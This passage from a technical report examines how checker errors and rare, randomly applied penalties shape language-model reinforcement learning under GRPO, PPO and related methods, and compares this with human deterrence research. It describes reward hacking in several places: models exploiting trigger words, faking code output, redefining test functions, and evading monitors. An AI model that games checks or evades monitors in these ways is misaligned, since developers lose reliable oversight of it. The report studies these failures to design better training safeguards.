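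The corrections made a much larger difference in a test with artificial errors. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered a smaller model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, whereas the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. J was at least 0.35 for both formats, so the model of Rad and colleagues would predict some improvement even without a correction.

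It isn't clear why the corrections help so much. If the error rates are constant, noise in the uncorrected reward multiplies the average REINFORCE update by J without changing its direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) therefore describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The corrected runs also omitted GRPO's usual normalisation, which may explain part of the gain.

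### Coin-flip errors and systematic errors

A single value of J fully describes a checker only if its errors are random. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response once the true verdict is known, and systematic if it does. For example, a checker that accepts any answer containing a certain word makes systematic errors, which a model can learn to cause or avoid.

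Models tolerate random errors well in some settings. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and, with a fixed probability ε, reversed every test result for a group of programs. Each reversal negates the group's advantages, so the average advantage is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. This factor is also J, because both error rates are ε. With flip rates up to 20%, the average score on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. It fell by 2.0 points at 30% and much further from 40% upwards. At 20%, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point.

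Flipping the results of individual programs did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were flipped at the same rate and 90.0% with clean rewards. The average reward for each program is the same in both cases, but individual errors also change a group's standard deviation, and GRPO's division by it isn't linear. The result for individual flips comes from only two training runs.

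Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors in verdicts on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the true answer. Randomly flipping verdicts mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common mathematical format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers had more varied effects. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving.

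In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers*, a review published in October 2026, reports that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In the "Certainly" run, the model opened its answers with the word and mostly went on to reason correctly. Accuracy fell so far with "python" because the model wrote imitation Python code followed by an invented output.

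Few responses contain such a word at the start of training, so the initial error rate can be very low and J close to 1. As training makes the word more common, J falls. A lie detector used in training could lose accuracy in the same way. A checker that makes fewer errors can also do more harm. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker whose mistakes lay only on one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while one that made more mistakes, on both sides, only stopped further improvement.

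Randomness can protect against this exploitation. According to the review, the model didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. A wrong answer with such a word earns 0.5 on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns once the model solves more than half the problems. Using a perfect checker on some steps also helped. Using it at every tenth step turned a permanent shortfall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger word.

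### Errors in a real test suite

The errors in these experiments were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied the natural errors in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems with about three tests each. These errors are the same every time, so they don't average out over training. The experiment trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

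The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but hardly affected what the model learned. On separate problems, the model trained with the larger test set scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, even when training ran twice as long. The untrained model produced the same kinds of faulty program, which suggests that training didn't teach the model to exploit the tests.

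The contrast with the trigger words probably comes from what the model can generalise, since one word fools the checker on every problem while a gap in a test suite usually helps on only one. The result may not extend to more capable models, because the experiment covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set found that only about 48% were truly wrong. The developers also sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted the errors later rewarded in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

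### How well the wider evidence supports the theory

*Checking the Checkers* compared 58 studies of checker errors. Its main conclusion is that the type of error matters more than the rate. Errors that a model can learn to trigger make it stop improving or collapse, while random errors mostly slow its learning. The review describes this as well supported, but only in a narrow range of settings. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

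Random errors sometimes do more damage than J predicts. In one study in the review, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model.

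Some models also improve when J is zero. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entirely random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the training algorithm may reinforce behaviour that already works. Other model families gained little or got worse, so an improvement in a Qwen model doesn't by itself show that the reward was informative.

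The review also found that different checkers tend to make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Because these error rates can change as the policy changes, the review recommends measuring both on the model's own responses at the beginning and end of training. It also warns that the available corrections assume errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When wrong verdicts were correlated with the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

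## Rare, heavy penalties inside training algorithms

The same policy is best whether every violation incurs a penalty of 1.2 or one in ten, chosen at random, incurs a penalty of 12. But training algorithms have to find that policy from a limited number of samples, and many of them cap or rescale rewards. Limited sampling and altered rewards both affect rare, heavy penalties much more than frequent, light ones.

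### Waiting for the first penalty

If the inspector checks each violation with probability p, the chance that n violations all go unpenalised is (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is 0.001 and the penalty is 1,200, which again averages 1.2 per violation. The chance that 1,000 violations all go unpenalised is 0.999^1000, or 37%. Until the first penalty, training is the same as it would be with no penalty. A 95% chance of at least one penalty takes about 3,000 violations, compared with 29 when p is 0.1.

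The policy keeps changing in the meantime, because each unpenalised violation makes further violations more likely. When a penalty arrives, the update can be very large. For the earlier one-parameter policy, with a violation probability of 50%, a step size of 0.01 and no baseline, a penalty of 12 lowers θ by 0.055. A penalty of 1,200 lowers it by about 6, which cuts the violation probability from 50% to 0.25% in one step.

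That jump suits the designer because this policy has only one thing to learn. In a language model, the same parameters support many abilities, and an update of that size would probably damage some of them. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports tests of penalty weights from 100 to 1,000 in a control task. At 100, the policy got too little signal to learn the constraint, and at 1,000, the updates varied so much that training became unstable.

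### Why rare penalties save few inspections

Let c be the expected penalty, p × f. The variance of the penalty on a single violation is

f² × p × (1 − p) = c² × (1 − p)/p

With c fixed at 1.2, the variance is zero when the inspector checks everything and 12.96 when p is 0.1. The higher the variance, the more violations training must sample before the average becomes clear. In the running example, a violation scores 0.2 less than compliance on average. The table shows how many sampled violations make that difference twice the standard error of the estimated average, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

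| Inspection probability | Penalty | Variance | Violations needed | Violations inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 144 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 12.96 | 1,296 | 130 |
| 0.001 | 1,200 | 1,439 | about 144,000 | 144 |

Checking less often slightly increases the number of inspections an agent needs to learn the average penalty, and greatly increases the number of violations it must commit. Becker's argument avoids this problem because his offenders already know the probability and the punishment. A learner has to discover the average from experience, so the reduction in inspections that Becker described begins only after it has done so.

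A wider margin greatly reduces the number of violations and inspections needed. If the penalty is 24 instead of 12, with p still at 0.1, the expected penalty is 2.4 and a violation scores 1.4 less than compliance on average. About 106 violations and 11 inspections are then enough. A designer who must check rarely should therefore set the penalty well above the minimum, provided the algorithm preserves the penalty's size.

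### Capped rewards

Many algorithms don't preserve it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven video games with very different scoring scales. During training the developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one step size would suit all the games. They warned that this might hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

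As in the earlier clipping example, every penalised violation scores −1 under this rule. The average score for a violation is 1 − 2p, so the inspector has to check more than half of all violations to deter any. With a looser cap, where no reward can fall below −c, the requirement is

p > 1/(1 + c)

At an inspection probability of 0.1, the cap must therefore allow scores below −9.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if every nonzero reward exceeds the cap, the agent maximises how often it receives positive rewards instead of their sum. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts are worth far more than pellets, but an agent trained with capped rewards didn't value them more. Pop-Art, an alternative to capping, rescales the network's prediction targets without discarding the differences in reward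 size, and an agent trained with it learned to hunt ghosts. Performance in some other games got worse, because restoring the true rewards also changed which strategy earned the most reward.

### Capped updates

PPO limits the update instead of the reward. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. PPO maximises the average of

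min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If A is negative, this expression stops changing once ρ falls below 1 − ε, and that sample no longer pushes the probability down. A batch of data can therefore reduce the probability of a penalised action by about 20% before the limit takes effect. A penalty of 1,200 reaches the limit sooner than a penalty of 12 but has the same limit.

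As a rough example, suppose each batch contains one violation and every update changes its probability by the maximum of 20%. The probability rises when the inspector misses the violation and falls when the inspector catches it. After nine misses and one catch, the violation is about four times as likely as before (1.2⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 4.1).

Real training falls between this case and the uncapped one. The first update on each batch starts from ρ = 1, where the limit has no effect, so a larger penalty still makes that update larger. The limit is also asymmetric. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that when the advantage is negative, a response whose probability has already risen too far still receives the full downward push.

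### Group normalisation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can almost completely cancel the effect of a penalty's size. Li and colleagues prove that no response in a group of G can have an advantage larger than √(G − 1) in either direction, which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. In the running example, if the inspector catches one of four violations in a group of eight, the caught response has an advantage of −2.63. A penalty of 12 therefore already produces 99% of the largest possible negative advantage.

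As one reward in a group of eight becomes extreme, the other seven advantages all approach the same value, which is +0.38 if the extreme reward is negative. A heavy penalty on one program therefore removes most of the difference in advantage between correct and incorrect programs in the rest of its group.

The division can also reverse the direction of learning, as a calculation original to this report shows. In a group of eight responses, four are violations that gain 1 each. The inspector checks each violation independently with probability p and never errs. For the one-parameter policy, the group changes θ in proportion to the sum of the four violations' advantages, and a positive sum makes violations more likely.

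If the inspector catches none of them, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each violator's advantage is +1 and the sum is +4. If the inspector catches k of them and the penalty is very large, the caught violators have an advantage of −√((8 − k)/k) each, and everyone else has √(k/(8 − k)). The violators' advantages then sum to

−k × √((8 − k)/k) + (4 − k) × √(k/(8 − k)) = −4 × √(k/(8 − k))

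The table gives the sums for an inspection probability of 0.1.

| Violators caught | Chance | Sum, very large penalty | Sum, penalty of 12 | Sum, penalty of 12, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | +4.00 | +4.00 | +2 |
| 1 | 29.2% | −1.51 | −1.05 | −4 |
| 2 | 4.9% | −2.31 | −2.03 | −10 |
| 3 | 0.4% | −3.10 | −2.95 | −16 |
| 4 | 0.01% | −4.00 | −4.00 | −22 |
| Average | | +2.06 | +2.21 | −0.40 |

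GRPO therefore reinforces violations in the running example, although they have the lower expected reward. A penalty of 1.2 on every violation has the same average but gives a sum of −4 every time. The rare penalty fails because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation before averaging over groups. This magnifies the gain from violating in groups with no penalty, where the standard deviation is small, and shrinks the penalty in groups that have one, where it is large.

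Raising the penalty cannot lower the average below the value in the middle column. With a very large penalty, the average turns negative when the inspection probability exceeds about 25%. With a penalty of 12, the threshold is about 27%, compared with 8.3% under the ordinary compliance condition.

The threshold also depends on how common violations are. For a very large penalty, it is 22% if six of the eight responses are violations, 35% if two are, and 50% if only one is. A single violation has an advantage of +2.65 if it is not caught and −2.65 if it is, so its average advantage changes sign at 50%.

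Penalties can therefore stop working as violations become rarer. Suppose the inspector checks 30% of responses and the penalty is very large. Averaged over the random make-up of the groups, training pushes the violation rate down when it is above about 36% and up when it is below, so the rate would settle there. If the inspection probability is below about 22%, training pushes the violation rate up on average whatever its current level, and the policy drifts towards violating all the time.

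The thresholds for a rare bonus mirror those for a rare penalty. If one response in eight is a violation, a very large bonus for inspected compliance needs an inspection probability of 22%, whereas a penalty needs 50%. The bonus also needs 50% when compliance is the rare behaviour. Under GRPO, a random bonus is therefore better at maintaining compliance, and a random penalty is better at reducing violations that are already common.

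These results don't contradict Rad and colleagues, whose theory covers only rewards of 0 and 1. The reversal requires a third reward value, because it comes from violations that earn the agent a gain, which it usually keeps.

### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. They were concerned about a different effect of the division, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. But their change also fixes the problem with rare penalties. In the group of eight, the violators' advantages now sum to 2 − kf/2. Since the inspector catches 4p violators on average, the average sum is

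2 − 2pf = 2 × (1 − pf)

This is negative exactly when the expected penalty exceeds the gain of 1, as in the compliance condition. The last column of the table shows this for the running example.

The division is the only step in calculating the advantage that changes what training maximises. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean is equivalent to comparing each response with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor that the step size can absorb.

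Dr. GRPO also removes standard GRPO's division by response length. That division makes the update per token (the unit of text a model produces) smaller for longer responses, so a long response containing a violation is penalised less per token than a short one.

However, *Noise-corrected GRPO* notes that the division lowers the variance of the updates and makes training more stable. Without it, the sum in the example ranges from +2 to −22, and the rare penalty again causes all its sampling problems.

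Whether removing the division by the standard deviation helps depends on the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results with a noisy reward that gave every response a slightly different score. If the true differences within a group are small, the division magnifies the noise. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

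*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more serious failure in agents that carry out long tasks and rarely succeed. The experimenters added a small reward for accurate predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, the division magnified this reward into a full-sized signal, and training collapsed. When they subtracted the mean but did not divide, the same reward did no serious damage. Groups without an inspection cause a similar problem, because their responses differ only in the gain from violating.

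No one has tested the 25% threshold on a trained model, but a similar calculation closely predicted the result of training with another reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gave a bonus for diverse answers and calculated the balance between two answers at which training should settle. For groups of four, the division moved the predicted balance from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

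### Penalty size and frequency in language-model training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) came closest to testing random penalties in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 400 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16 and the usual division. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. A monitor checked every response, and the training program penalised any response flagged for cheating.

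Some of the monitors were simulated by randomly reversing the true answer, so that they were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing cheating and preserving performance. Wong and colleagues say the results fit the expected rewards. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

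These experiments show that an average-based prediction can hold under GRPO when penalties are frequent. They didn't test rare penalties, because even the 50% monitor flagged half of all cheating. Wong and colleagues also compared ways of applying the monitor. It had to intervene enough to suppress cheating, but frequent or heavy penalties dominated the reward and encouraged the model to evade the monitor.

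*HACKTRACE* (2026) changed the size of the penalty instead. The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and subtracted λ times a monitor's score (between 0 and 1) from the reward for passing the visible tests. In extended training with λ = 1, the cheating rate was 0.0% with the HACKTRACE monitor and 50.9% with a rival monitor that used the model's own reports. With λ = 0.5, HACKTRACE did worse than its rival. The size of a penalty can therefore matter a lot, but these runs involved no random inspection, since every response received a penalty in proportion to its score.

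Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied how often a lie detector caught deception but kept the reward sizes fixed. None of these experiments lowered the inspection probability and raised the penalty so that their product stayed constant. This trade-off, which is central to Becker's argument, therefore appears to be untested in language-model training, and the predictions about it are based on calculation.

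### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to check more responses. With standard GRPO, a very large penalty and groups of eight, checking at least half of all responses is enough at any violation rate. A designer who can't check that many can remove the division by the group's standard deviation, or normalise the task reward and the penalty separately.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the second method. When a program adds the penalty to the reward before normalising, the penalty's effective weight is the designer's chosen weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the penalty and divided by the standard deviation of the combined reward. Raising the chosen weight also raises the combined standard deviation, which cancels much of the increase. Their method standardises the reward and the penalty separately within the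 group, then adds the results using the chosen weights. In a simulated grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, it kept closer to the specified limits without losing task performance. *RLVP* also normalises its penalties separately.

Their experiments didn't involve rare inspections, but the group of eight shows why the method should help. The task reward always adds 4 to the violators' summed advantage. If the inspector catches k violators, the penalty adds −4w√(k/(8 − k)), where w is its weight relative to the task reward. At an inspection probability of 0.1, the summed advantage is negative on average once w exceeds about 7.1. The required weight depends on the number of violators, but 12 is enough for any mix. A heavier penalty can again make up for rare inspections because the program applies the weight after the normalisation.

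Larger groups help when they contain several violations. If violating brings no gain of its own, a rare penalty under GRPO pushes in the right direction, but weakly. Bay and Yearick's formulas cover this case, in which every reward has one of two values. If half the responses are violations and one in ten violations is caught, 5% of responses receive a penalty. The average update from a group of eight is then only 54% as large as that from a very large group, and reaching 95% takes a group of 69.

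When violating does bring a gain, the group must be large enough to correct the direction as well. In the running example with half the responses violating, groups of 64 still reinforce violations, but groups of 128 deter them. With a very large penalty, groups of 32 are enough. But if violations become so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, the 50% threshold applies again whatever the group size. Calculating one standard deviation for the whole training batch has much the same effect as using a very large group. Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in reinforcement learning.

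Importance weighting makes better use of a limited number of inspections. It divides each inspected result by the probability of inspecting it, so that the sample represents all the responses. The running example is a simple case, because a penalty of 12 is 1.2 divided by 0.1. The method becomes more useful when the designer can guess where violations are.

Suppose a fast filter marks 200 out of 1,000 programs as suspicious, and these contain 90 of the 100 violations. An expert has time to read 100 programs. Choosing them at random gives a penalty variance of 12.96 per violation. If the expert instead reads a random 30% of the suspicious programs and a random 5% of the others, the penalties become 1.2/0.3 = 4 and 1.2/0.05 = 24. Every violation still has an expected penalty of 1.2, but the average variance falls to 5.76. The expert must still read some of the other programs, because otherwise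 violations among them would carry no penalty.

With GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantage after normalisation. One way is to inspect every response in a randomly chosen tenth of the groups and multiply the advantages in those groups by 10. In an inspected group the inspector catches all the violators, so any penalty above the gain makes the violators' advantages sum to −4 before weighting. The average over all groups is then

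0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 × 4 = −0.4

The inspections take the same resources as before, but training now reduces violations. Training only on the inspected groups also reduces them and needs no weight, but the model then learns nothing about the task from the other nine tenths of its responses.

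## Certainty against severity in people and simulated learners

Becker's model predicts that the mix of probability and severity makes no difference to risk-neutral offenders if the expected penalty stays the same. Economists and psychologists have tested this on people by raising the inspection probability and lowering the fine to match. In most of these experiments the mix mattered, but which mix works better seems to depend on whether people know the odds or have to learn them from experience.

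### When people know the odds

In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) paid 139 students at the University of Queensland to decide 30 times whether to comply with a regulation. Compliance had a fixed cost. Students who violated the regulation paid a fine if they were inspected and nothing otherwise. They knew the cost, the inspection probability and the fine, and one of the 30 decisions, drawn at random, counted towards their pay.

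In 16 of the decisions, compliance cost more than the expected fine, so a risk-neutral student would never have complied. In these decisions, large, unlikely fines deterred more students than small, likely ones. Friesen made ten comparisons between schemes with the same compliance cost and the same expected fine. The larger fine produced significantly more compliance in six of them and significantly less in one. For example, when compliance cost $13 and the expected fine was $8, 44% of students complied under the larger fine and 13% under the smaller, more likely one. In the exception, where compliance cost $5 and the expected fine was $4, compliance rose from 33% to 49% as the inspection probability went from 20% to 40%, then fell to 17% at 60%.

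Risk aversion probably explains the main result, because a risk-averse person dislikes a small chance of a large loss more than a large chance of a small one. Friesen measured risk preferences beforehand with a series of lotteries and classed 83% of the students as risk-averse. Students who chose the safe lottery more often also complied more often.

The running example resembles a different set of Friesen's decisions, in which the expected fine exceeded the cost of complying. The mix of probability and fine mattered much less in those decisions. Of six comparisons, four showed no significant difference, one favoured the larger fine and one favoured the more likely fine.

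Friesen also describes an earlier experiment by Block and Gerety (1995), in which students responded more to an increase in the size of a fine, while prisoners responded more to an increase in its probability. Prisoners who enjoy risk would behave this way, but a separate measure of risk attitudes showed no difference between the two groups.

Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested the role of risk preferences. Severity deterred their risk-averse participants more than certainty did, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that certainty should matter more than severity to people who like risk. This held when the sanction was so severe and frequent that the offence lost money on average, but not when the offence broke even or was profitable. A taste for risk therefore explains at best part of why certainty seems to matter more outside the laboratory.

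### Evidence from crime and driving

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, summarised the field evidence in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on a review by Nagin. The summary concludes that the chance of being caught deters crime far more than even very harsh punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. One reason it gives is that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes.

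*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) found a similar pattern in speed-camera records for more than a million cars. Receiving a ticket cut a driver's rate of speeding by a third and the rate of re-offending by 70%, while a higher fine added little. Because the study measured how drivers respond to a penalty they have experienced, it doesn't show what would happen if the authorities installed more cameras and lowered the fines to match.

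Crime statistics are also hard to interpret because, as Friesen points out, crime rates and policing can each affect the other, and researchers have to estimate the chance of punishment without knowing how many offences took place. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems but leave out shame, prison and other consequences that matter in real life.

Offenders can also respond more to certainty than to severity without any taste for risk. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that this can happen when offenders forfeit their gains on being caught. A violation then yields (1 − p) × g − p × f on average, where p is the inspection probability, g is the gain and f is the penalty. Raising p therefore reduces the expected gain as well as increasing the expected penalty. If g is 1, f is 2 and p is 0.3, the average is 0.1. Doubling the penalty lowers it to −0.5,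 whereas doubling the inspection probability lowers it to −0.8. The same applies to a coding model that loses its task reward whenever a reviewer catches a violation.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested whether a heavier penalty makes people expect more policing. They put 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for a charity, knowing the sanction but not the chance of detection. When someone had set the sanction deliberately, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities alongside higher sanctions. But potential offenders' average estimates of the detection probability hardly changed with the sanction. A heavier penalty therefore seems unlikely to correct people's estimates when they can't observe the inspections.

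### Learning the odds from experience

*Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* distinguishes decisions from description, where people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from decisions from experience, where they choose repeatedly and learn from the results. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them. In an experiment cited in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

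Experience tends to have the opposite effect. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) cites a repeated-choice task in which most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 32 to a certain loss of 3, even though the gamble's average loss is larger, at 3.2.

A common explanation is that people rely on a few remembered outcomes, and a small sample often contains no rare events. Suppose an agent in the running example recalls five past violations at random and violates again if their average score is above zero. The chance that all five escaped inspection is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in which case the average is 1 and the agent violates. If one of the five incurred the penalty, the average is −1.4 and the agent complies. The agent therefore violates 59% of the time, although compliance has the higher expected reward. The table gives the same calculation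 for other schemes with an expected penalty of 1.2.

| Inspection probability | Penalty | How often the agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 120 | 95% |

As long as this agent recalls only five outcomes, neither further experience nor a heavier penalty reduces its violations. With an inspection probability of 0.1, raising the penalty from 12 to 1,200 leaves the violation rate at 59%, because the size of a penalty can't influence an agent that recalls no penalties. More frequent inspection does reduce violations. *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* argues that mild, frequent enforcement succeeds because it makes responsible behaviour the more rewarding choice in most small samples.

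Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, ran four studies in which a total of 816 students and online participants faced repeated temptations to break a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines of the same expected value, even when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance. The advantage of frequent inspections was greater for participants who had violated more often without enforcement, and greater when the rare inspections were rarer. It disappeared at moderate inspection probabilities.

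This last result complicates the comparison with Friesen's experiment, where the inspection probability averaged 56%. The experiments differed in both how often inspections happened and what participants knew, so knowing the odds may not explain the whole difference in their results.

Rare penalties may also leave people unsure what caused them. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* found that when an action is rarely penalised, people do not always learn from experience or explicit information that it causes the penalty, even if the penalty is severe.

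### Gentle, continuous punishment

Erev and colleagues studied an enforcer who can impose only a limited number of punishments. One policy spreads them evenly over all violators. If everyone violates, each person's risk is low, so widespread violation can sustain itself. The other policy punishes every violation mildly until the punishments run out. Under this policy, nobody wants to be among the first violators, and a fine only slightly larger than the gain from violating is enough to deter rational people.

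They simulated this policy with agents that learn from small samples. Four agents chose between obeying and violating in each of 200 rounds. A violation gained 2 points and risked a fine of 3. The agents explored at random some of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimated value, which was

0.25 × (average of all past payoffs) + 0.75 × (average of a small sample)

The sample contained up to nine past rounds and always included the latest. The agents violated 79% of the time when the enforcer punished one violator per round, but only 10% of the time when the enforcer used the same 200 punishments on the first 200 violations.

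Erev and colleagues then lowered the probability of detecting each violation and raised the fine to keep the expected fine at 3. This exceeded the gain of 2, but the gentle policy stopped working as detection became rarer.

| Detection probability | Fine | Violations under the gentle policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 54% |

At a detection probability of 0.1, spreading the punishments evenly gave a rate of 60%, so the gentle policy lost nearly all its advantage. Erev and colleagues estimate that the policy is useful only when the detection probability is above about 0.3.

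In a laboratory version, 80 students in groups of four repeatedly chose between two unmarked buttons without knowing how many points either gave. One always gave 1 point. Choosing the other counted as a violation and gave 3 points, or 0 if the enforcer punished it. Students violated 67% of the time when the enforcer gave one punishment per round, and 8% of the time when it punished every early violation. The second policy also used fewer punishments, an average of 56 per group compared with more than 190. The penalty was the same size under both policies, so the experiment shows the value of early, reliable punishment but doesn't test a trade-off between probability and severity.

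The exam study covered seven university courses, each of which held its final exam in two rooms. Proctors normally began by drawing a seating map, which can later support a serious charge of cheating. In one of the two rooms, the researchers told proctors to draw the map 50 minutes into the exam, which left them free to give warnings and disapproving looks at the start. Students in that room reported less cheating in all seven courses. The researchers measured only perceived cheating and didn't record how often proctors gave warnings.

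### Simulated agents that punish one another

Some studies replace human participants with reinforcement learning agents. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 1.1 and the cooperator lost 0.1. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and it lost some of its own payoff for each penalty it imposed.

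Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. Cooperation increased gradually with the size of the penalty when the cost of punishing was low, but abruptly when the cost was high. At a cost of 0.4 per penalty, cooperation died out with penalties of 0.60 to 0.62 but reached a high level at 0.63 and above. In some conditions near such a threshold, identical settings could lead to either outcome. The level of cooperation at a given cost could also depend on whether the cost had been gradually raised or gradually lowered to that point.

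The average payoffs in a single round help explain why two outcomes are possible. Against a cooperating neighbour, defection gains 0.1 but brings an expected penalty of 0.2 times the penalty's size, so cooperation has the higher average payoff if the penalty exceeds 0.5. Against a defecting neighbour, cooperation always has the lower payoff, and punishing the neighbour reduces it further. Cooperation therefore depends on cooperators being near each other. In the abrupt cases, most agents first learned to defect, and cooperation recovered only if small clusters of cooperators survived and grew.

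A higher probability of punishment generally increased cooperation too. But Zhao and colleagues didn't hold the expected penalty constant, so their results can't show whether probability or severity matters more.

In that model, the designers fixed the chance that a cooperator would punish. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) let the agents learn when to punish. Each population had five agents trained with deep Q-networks. When one agent punished another, the punisher lost 10 and the target lost 3, but the punisher received a reward if the target had defected. With a reward of 7, punishing a defector left the punisher 3 worse off, the agents didn't learn to punish, and cooperation failed. With a reward of 12, it left the punisher 2 better off, and every population learned to cooperate. The defector's penalty was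 the same in both versions, so the outcome depended on whether other agents gained by imposing it.

When agents could punish only their own partners, much of the early punishment fell on cooperators. Punishing cooperators weakens the incentive to cooperate in the same way as an inspector's false positives, and cooperation didn't rise quickly until about episode 350 of 2,000. It rose sooner when agents outside a game did the punishing, because they punished defectors more accurately at first. How often agents were punished changed as they learned, so this study doesn't separate the effects of probability and severity either.

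### What carries over to language-model training

None of these experiments used a language model trained by policy gradient, so the comparison has to rest on how the algorithms work. Such a model resembles people who learn from experience in that its updates depend on the penalties it actually receives in training.

Unlike the small-sample learner, which is insensitive to the size of a rare penalty, plain REINFORCE gives the penalty its full weight when steps are small and there are enough samples, because the model's parameters accumulate the effects of all batches. Reward clipping and GRPO's group normalisation reduce the influence of a penalty's size, so frequency matters more than severity, as it often does for people. The calculated GRPO threshold of about 25% is close to the limit of 0.3 that Erev and colleagues found, but the two have different causes.

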